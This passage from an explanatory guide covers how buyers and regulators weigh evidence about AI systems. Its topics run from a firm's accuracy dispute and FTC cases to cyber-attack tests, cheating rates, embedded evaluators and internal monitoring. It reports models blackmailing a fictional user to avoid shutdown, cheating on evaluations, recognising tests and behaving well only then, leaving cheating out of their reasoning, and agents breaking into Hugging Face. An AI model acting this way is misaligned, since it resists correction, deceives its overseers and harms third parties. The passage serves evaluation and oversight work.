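| All, at acceptance | 90% | $30 | | |
| All, now | 80% | $0 | | |

Larch-2 does as well on each type as it did in the published tests. Only the mix of types has changed, so Larch's 90% and the firm's 80% are both correct.

To reproduce the failure, the firm sends Larch some of the failed returns with the drafts, dates and settings, and watches Larch run them. If Larch gets them right, the two sides compare their set-ups one setting at a time. If Larch also gets them wrong, it can no longer blame the way the firm uses the system.

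The firm can stop using Larch-2 for handwritten invoices straight away. If the firm files 2,400 returns a year and Larch charges $10 for each one drafted, using Larch-2 for all of them now loses the firm $24,000 a year, while using it only for the 960 typed returns gains $33,600.

If the contract covers handwritten invoices, the firm can ask Larch to fix the problem and then have the system retested. The retest needs new handwritten returns, and some typed ones in case the repair made the system worse at those. Running the old and new versions on the same cases, as the four health systems did, shows whether the repair helped. The firm also needs to check that the new version is good enough, because a model can double its precision and still raise mostly false alarms. A repair helps only customers who install it, and in August 2025 more than 100 organisations were still using Epic's original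 sepsis model.

**A lower price** makes sense only if the system still saves money, and Larch-2 doesn't at 80%. At 85%, it would save $15 per return, half the original $30, so halving the fee to $5 would keep Larch's share of the saving at a third.

**The firm can reject the system or terminate the contract.** Rejection is simplest before acceptance. After that, the firm depends on the remedies in its contract and the law that governs it. It should compare the cost of leaving with the best result it could get by staying, which here is the $33,600 from typed returns. If the firm could not separate the two kinds of invoice and Larch could not repair the system, termination would pay for itself within a year as long as leaving cost less than $24,000.

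A buyer can avoid some of this by testing the system on live cases before anyone relies on it. Before deciding whether to use Epic's model, Mass General Brigham ran it for more than five months with the scores hidden from clinicians, then compared its predictions with what happened.

### When the advertised figure was misleading

Workado advertised a tool as 98% accurate at telling AI-written text from human writing. In April 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission announced a proposed settlement over the claim. It said independent testing had found the tool only 53% accurate on general-purpose text.

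The FTC's complaint in *In the Matter of Workado, LLC* shows that the tool's overall accuracy was 98.3% on academic text and at best 74.5% on other text. The 53.2% figure is the share of AI-written text that the tool caught, and doesn't measure how well it recognised human writing. The fair comparison is therefore between the two overall accuracy figures, 98.3% and 74.5%, which is still a large gap.

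If half of the texts in the second test were AI-written, and the 74.5% and 53.2% come from the same test, the tool correctly cleared about 96% of the human-written texts. Its precision would again depend on the share of texts that were AI-written. If one in ten articles sent to an editor were AI-written, about two in five of the articles the tool flagged would be human work.

The testers were independent of Workado, but they had built the model themselves, as students in Norway working on an undergraduate thesis. They trained it on summaries of research papers. According to the complaint, Workado used their model, advertised it mainly for use on marketing copy, and ran no tests of its own on such text. Workado also claimed that the tool had been trained on blog posts and Wikipedia.

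Epic had tested its model on hospital patients, and its critics disagreed with a definition. Workado's case differs mainly in that the company used a figure for one kind of text to sell its tool for another kind, although the students' published results already showed that the tool did worse on that second kind. Workado's case ended in a settlement, so no court ruled on the allegations.

The FTC approved the final order by three votes to none. The order bars Workado from making claims about how well its detection products work unless it already has competent and reliable evidence. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) explains that the evidence must be sufficient in quantity, quality and timeliness. Workado must keep the evidence and describe it on the product's web page within a day of making a claim. The law firm Hudson Cook notes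 that the records must include test data, testing protocols and statistical analyses. The order lasts 20 years, but it gives customers no refunds.

The FTC has since become more lenient towards AI companies in some respects. In December 2025 it cancelled an earlier order against Rytr, which made a tool for writing customer reviews, partly because the order burdened innovation too much. But Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the FTC still intends to pursue companies that deceive customers about what their AI can do.

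On 27 August 2026, the FTC concluded a case against Cox Media Group and two other firms that had sold small businesses an "Active Listening" service. The service supposedly used AI to pick up conversations near smart devices and aim advertisements at the speakers. National Law Review's *FTC to Require Cox Media Group, Two Other Firms to Pay* (2026) summarises the allegation that the service used no voice data and that the firms were reselling email lists at a large markup. The FTC (2026) ordered the three firms to pay a total of $930,000 for Cox Media Group's customers.

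A refund guarantee can also be false. The FTC accused Air AI, which sold AI services to entrepreneurs, of misrepresenting its products' performance and its refund guarantee, and the company later settled. Paying only after the system passes an acceptance test is safer than relying on a refund. A buyer should also save dated copies of the advertisements. The complaint against Workado relied on copies of its website from October 2023 and April 2024.

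## Judging conflicting evidence about safety

A buyer who finds that a system does worse than advertised can measure the shortfall on her own cases and complain to the supplier. Mistakes about danger are harder to correct. If a developer wrongly claims that its model cannot break into computer networks, the first to find out may be the victims of an attack. Developers and regulators therefore have to judge such claims from tests, and the tests often disagree.

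### One success against several failures

Suppose Larch claims that Larch-2 cannot take over a small company's network by itself. Larch's own testers saw it fail, but an outside evaluator saw it succeed. The success deserves more weight, even if the two teams are equally competent. A model without the ability will rarely pass a well-built test, but a model with the ability may fail because the harness was poor, the budget ran out, or it recognised the test and held back.

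Bayes' rule gives a rough estimate of the extra weight. Suppose a model that has the ability succeeds in a test 60% of the time. If the model lacks the ability, a leaked answer or a grading fault still lets it succeed 2% of the time in a careful test and 30% of the time in a careless one. The table shows the probability that Larch-2 has the ability, assuming even odds before the tests and that the tests are independent.

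| Results | Careful tests | Careless tests |
|---|---|---|
| One success | 97% | 67% |
| One failure | 29% | 36% |
| One success and one failure | 92% | 53% |
| One success and three failures | 67% | 27% |

One success outweighs three failures, provided the tests were careful, so the reader should check a report of danger for errors before relying on it. This is usually manageable because there are few successful runs to examine. The reader needs to confirm that the model had no hint or leaked answer and that the grader recorded a real success.

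A model's failure on a test is harder to check than a success, because a reviewer would have to rule out that a better tester could have got more from the model. A failure is stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability when the tester tried hard to bring it out. If a careful test would reveal a real ability 95% of the time, a single failure lowers the probability that the model has it from 50% to about 5%.

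The same reasoning applies no matter who found the danger. If Larch had seen the model succeed and the outside evaluator had not, the reader should believe Larch, because it knows its model better and had a commercial reason to want the model to fail.

### Kimi K3 and the simulated network

Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July two government institutes, Britain's UK AISI and America's CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers two tests.

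The public version of ExploitBench tests models on 41 recent flaws in Chrome and gives credit for each stage of an attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the strongest earlier open-weight model. The leading US models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 did not reach the last stage, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take control of the target, on any of the flaws. The leading US models reached it on an average of 20.

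The other test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. An attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, while the leading US models got to step 28.5. But Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts.

Kimi K3's one complete run shows that it can carry out a serious attack, even though it scored zero on ExploitBench. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that the model can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone tells it to and gives it a way into the network.

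The run gives little evidence of how reliably it can do so, because one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.3% to 45%. If the true rate is 10%, a tester who stopped after five attempts would have had a 59% chance of seeing no success. Kimi K3 fully exploited none of the 41 flaws, which suggests that it would fully exploit fewer than about 7% of similar ones, but this estimate applies only to the same harness and budget. The institutes also ran only a selection of their tests because of the way the model was hosted.

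A model's failure on a test can also become outdated when the model is updated but keeps its name. In UK AISI's tests, a newer checkpoint of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts. No model had completed that network before.

### Unrealistic tests and missing safeguards

A success proves that a model can do a task under test conditions, which may be easier than real ones. "The Last Ones" has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route through the network that its builders deliberately included. Kimi K3's success is therefore poor evidence that it could break into a well-defended bank.

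Realism also affects how worrying a one-in-ten success rate is. If attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 22 times has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. A failed attempt in the simulation uses only computing time, but on a real network it might alert the staff. Even then, an attacker who doesn't care which company he robs can move on to another.

Unrealistic test conditions are a bigger problem for claims about what a model will do than for claims about what it can do. In 2025 Anthropic gave models access to the emails of a fictional user who planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Some responded with blackmail. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that the researchers had set out to produce this result. Aengus Lynch, who led the study, described closing off the model's other options one at a time.

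UK AISI criticised many such studies that July for relying on anecdotes and lacking hypotheses and control conditions. A control here could be the same emails without the threat of shutdown, to test whether the threat causes the blackmail. Lynch defended shocking demonstrations on the grounds that they teach people what the risks look like. They show that the behaviour is possible, but a high rate of blackmail in a story built to produce it shouldn't outweigh a low rate in realistic work.

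Test results also depend on whether safeguards are on. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the US models' system-level safeguards to measure the most the models could do, but customers get versions with the safeguards on. If a US developer reported that its product refused these tasks, that would not contradict the institutes' result, because the institutes tested a different system. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

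Which test result matters depends on who might misuse the model. If a criminal has an ordinary subscription and can't get round the safeguards, the result with safeguards on is the better guide. The result with safeguards off matters if someone steals the weights or if they are public. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later released Kimi K3's weights, so users can run the model on their own machines, where Moonshot can't monitor them. A weaker model that anyone can download may therefore be more useful to a criminal than a stronger one with effective safeguards.

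### Gray Swan's measurements of cheating

One instance of cheating shows that a model can cheat, but not how often it does. On 1 December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan published new measurements on a public site called the Frontier Hazard Tracker, according to *Modelet e OpenAI dhe Anthropic manipulohen më rrallë*, an Albanian news report. The measurements cover 25 scenarios in which a model could get a high score without doing the task.

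UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8%. The rate was 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Chance can't plausibly explain the 59-point gap between Claude and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Even if each model either always or never cheated in a given scenario, leaving only 25 independent results per model, the standard error of the gap would be about 10 points. The gap between Astra and Claude is much less certain. Each scenario is worth 4 points, so a single scenario in which Claude nearly always cheats could account for the whole gap.

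The high rates prove that Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheat readily when they get the opportunity. Astra's low rate is weaker evidence of honesty, since it might cheat in situations that Gray Swan didn't include. METR had found unusually frequent cheating in OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI may have fixed the problem since then, or Gray Swan's scenarios may not trigger it. Running Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on both METR's and Gray Swan's tasks would help separate these explanations.

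The models also rank differently depending on the hazard. Gray Swan tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with attacks succeeding 2.3% of the time, compared with 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The rate for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64.7%, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. For a buyer whose agent will read strangers' emails, these figures matter more than the cheating rates.

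Gray Swan says it funds its public assessments itself and controls their conclusions. It has also worked with Nvidia on 12 new tests, but the partnership evidently didn't result in good scores for Nvidia. Nvidia's open models were among the worst on cheating, and Nemotron was the worst on prompt injection.

### When a model recognises the test

A low rate of misbehaviour in tests is also hard to trust if the model can distinguish tests from real work. Suppose a model would do something harmful in 2% of real tasks, but recognises four tests out of five and behaves well in those. Testers would see the harmful behaviour in 0.4% of tests. With 300 tests, they would have a 30% chance of seeing none, compared with 0.2% if the model recognised no tests. If it recognised every test, running more tests would not reveal the behaviour.

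By 2025, models could often distinguish tests from real use. Researchers from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the MATS training programme showed nine models 1,000 transcripts, half of them from tests. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports that on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on tasks where the model acts as an agent. Some models noticed formatting or artificial web pages, and some named the benchmark.

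All the models guessed "test" too often. This is slightly reassuring, because a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test would also behave well in some of its real work. But relying on these mistakes would be risky, and newer models may make them less often.

Training a model to behave better can also make it more likely to recognise a test, which makes its results harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), written with Apollo Research, describes how the two organisations trained models not to scheme, meaning not to pretend to share the developer's aims while secretly pursuing others. Covert misbehaviour fell, but the share of samples in which the model reasoned explicitly about being evaluated rose from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini and from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3. Apollo Research acknowledges that this awareness could explain part of the improvement.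 The figures count only cases where the model wrote down its suspicion, so the true rates may be higher.

Careful evaluators word their conclusions to match their evidence. As of July 2026, Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports finding no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it was compared with. Because this finding only compares models, it could be true even if all of them had recognised the tests and behaved well for that reason.

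Apollo Research argues that evaluators need to see and alter what happens inside a model. One method is steering, or changing the model's internal signals while it runs. If a tester suppresses the signals linked to suspecting a test and the model then misbehaves, its earlier good behaviour probably depended on that suspicion. Steering requires access to the model's weights, so evaluators of a closed model usually need the developer's cooperation.

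### Evaluators inside the company

Developers also hold unreleased checkpoints, training data and records of how their own staff use the models. These usage records are especially valuable because nobody designed them as a test. Embedded evaluation gives outsiders access to some of this material.

In early 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. According to METR (2026), Anthropic received a 26-page report, while a few of the employee's colleagues saw a redacted version. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, then each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages and the public received a broad summary. The two organisations could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

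In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded evaluators with the right to publish their key findings. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this with "employee-like access". CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms Anthropic announced on 15 October. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, and Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi quotes many of the terms.

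| Evaluator | Staff and duration | Access | Publication and redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, no end date stated | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams have, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Anthropic has no veto. It can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Two reports. OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
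| METR at OpenAI | Not stated | Checkpoints, training records and monitoring records from one large training run | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Selected models and OpenAI's alignment tests, with their results | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not stated | The inner workings of models during training | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

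METR has much wider access at Anthropic than at OpenAI. At OpenAI it can choose its own searches and experiments, but only within the company's largest reinforcement learning run (training that rewards a model for good results). METR proposed a broader survey of misbehaviour and asked to analyse internal incidents, such as the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI acknowledges that the agreed scope is narrower than METR's proposal.

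Anthropic doesn't give every evaluator the same terms as METR. It has three tiers of evaluators, and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is in the lowest, where evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Readers of a report by an "embedded evaluator at Anthropic" should therefore check the evaluator's tier before inferring anything from a lack of criticism.

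### Apollo's four claims

Apollo Research's task at OpenAI is to assess four claims about subversion, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. The right-hand column lists the evidence that would most clearly count against each claim.

| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Training did not incentivise subversion | Training tasks in which a model earned more by evading oversight than by failing honestly, especially if later checkpoints do it more |
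| Strong evaluations and attempts to provoke subversion do not elicit it | One verified case in a fair test, or subversion that appears when the tester suppresses the model's suspicion of a test |
| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | One genuine attempt in the records, even if it failed |
| The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | Cases of subversion, real or planted, that monitors miss when they read the model's reasoning |

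The evidence for one safety claim can depend on another claim. If monitors can't detect the reasoning behind subversion, a search of the records may find nothing even though models have attempted it. Apollo should therefore measure how well the monitors detect this reasoning before it interprets a search that finds nothing. It could do so by planting known cases in the records. If the monitors caught all of 100 varied examples, they would probably miss fewer than 3% of similar ones, although a real schemer might not resemble the examples.

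UK AISI found that models often left cheating out of their written reasoning, which is already some reason to doubt the claim about detection. Cheating on a test isn't necessarily subversion, but a monitor that reads only the reasoning would have the same difficulty detecting both.

No one can test the claim about internal use until its terms are defined. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general has since sued the company, alleging that this was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Whether any of these incidents counts against the claim depends on whether "internal use" includes evaluations and whether "subversion" includes breaking rules without hiding it. If Apollo and OpenAI settle these definitions only after seeing the records, they will find it easy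 to choose ones that exclude the awkward cases.

### What evaluators want and why companies resist

In September more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It sets out five conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent. The company doesn't own or govern them, has no other significant business with them, and doesn't make any payment depend on their findings.
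2. Companies embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them publish how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of company staff.
3. Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. Redactions are time-limited and protect only intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety.
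4. Companies don't retaliate over unwelcome findings, and evaluators' funding doesn't depend on pleasing them.
5. Evaluators have the access of highly privileged employees, including private conversations with relevant staff.

Some signatories run evaluation organisations that would benefit from these terms, but the condition about disagreements would help readers most. If two evaluators disagree and publish only wording they both accept, readers can't tell whether it is a confident conclusion or a compromise.

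OpenAI's agreements give evaluators far too little access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that no evaluator could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This might deter an employee who wanted to report a problem quietly.

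Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. This protects OpenAI from rumours and warns readers that information is missing, but it lets OpenAI withhold anything Apollo can't establish independently.

The companies choose their evaluators, which also raises concerns about independence. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and he sees Goodfire's task as close to contract work. Goodfire apparently declined the purchase, and its help may still make the models safer. But a reader should give its reassurance less weight than the same reassurance from an organisation without that history.

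The teams are also small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Six people can't read everything, but they can learn a lot from a random sample they choose themselves from complete records. With so little time, restricting what they may examine could harm the audit more than the lack of staff.

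The companies' main reason for these limits is to protect trade secrets. *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, in The Indian Express, reports that they worry evaluators could carry information to rivals. One measure under discussion would have stopped evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The worry is plausible, since METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI said in a statement to the US broadcaster NPR, carried by Boise State Public Radio, that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

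There can also be a safety reason for secrecy, because details of how a company speeds up its research could help others build dangerous models sooner. But readers may need the same details to judge the risk. Companies have also asked for changes beyond the removal of secrets. OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the report on the Hugging Face attack before it came out, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*. The researchers said the main conclusions stayed the same.

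### First reports and open disagreements

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on AI systems automating AI research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its models. METR objected to the survey's sample size, questions and framing, and thought the argument overlooked ways research could speed up substantially. A reader should have treated the question as open, since weak support for Anthropic's conclusion didn't make it false.

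On 5 November METR published its own investigation of how fast Anthropic's models were improving. It had worked with internal data from 12 August to 29 October, under a separate arrangement that began before the embedded programme. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but considered that figure very uncertain.

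Anthropic had earlier reported an acceleration of 1.7 times. METR calculated 1.9 times on the same index, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's figure is higher because METR included models Anthropic had not released. The difference is well within the margin of error, but an evaluator without internal access could not have made METR's calculation.

In November, METR also gave very little weight to an informal poll in which some employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. Giving the poll more weight would have made METR's findings more dramatic. METR had objected in May to a survey that Anthropic used in its own defence, and this consistency is a good reason to trust METR's judgement.

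Readers have to rely on that judgement more than they should because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. In a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap". He agreed with many of METR's conclusions. This makes the overall finding more credible, because a company asking its industry to slow down has little to gain from admitting that it is speeding up. However, Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and investors might welcome the news.

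Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already. McCandlish promised a report on where the company stands against its policy. If that report says the company is still below the threshold, readers should first check whether Cotra and Anthropic disagree about how fast research is going or about what the threshold means. More data could settle a dispute about speed, but in a dispute about meaning, Anthropic would be judging its own compliance with a policy it wrote.
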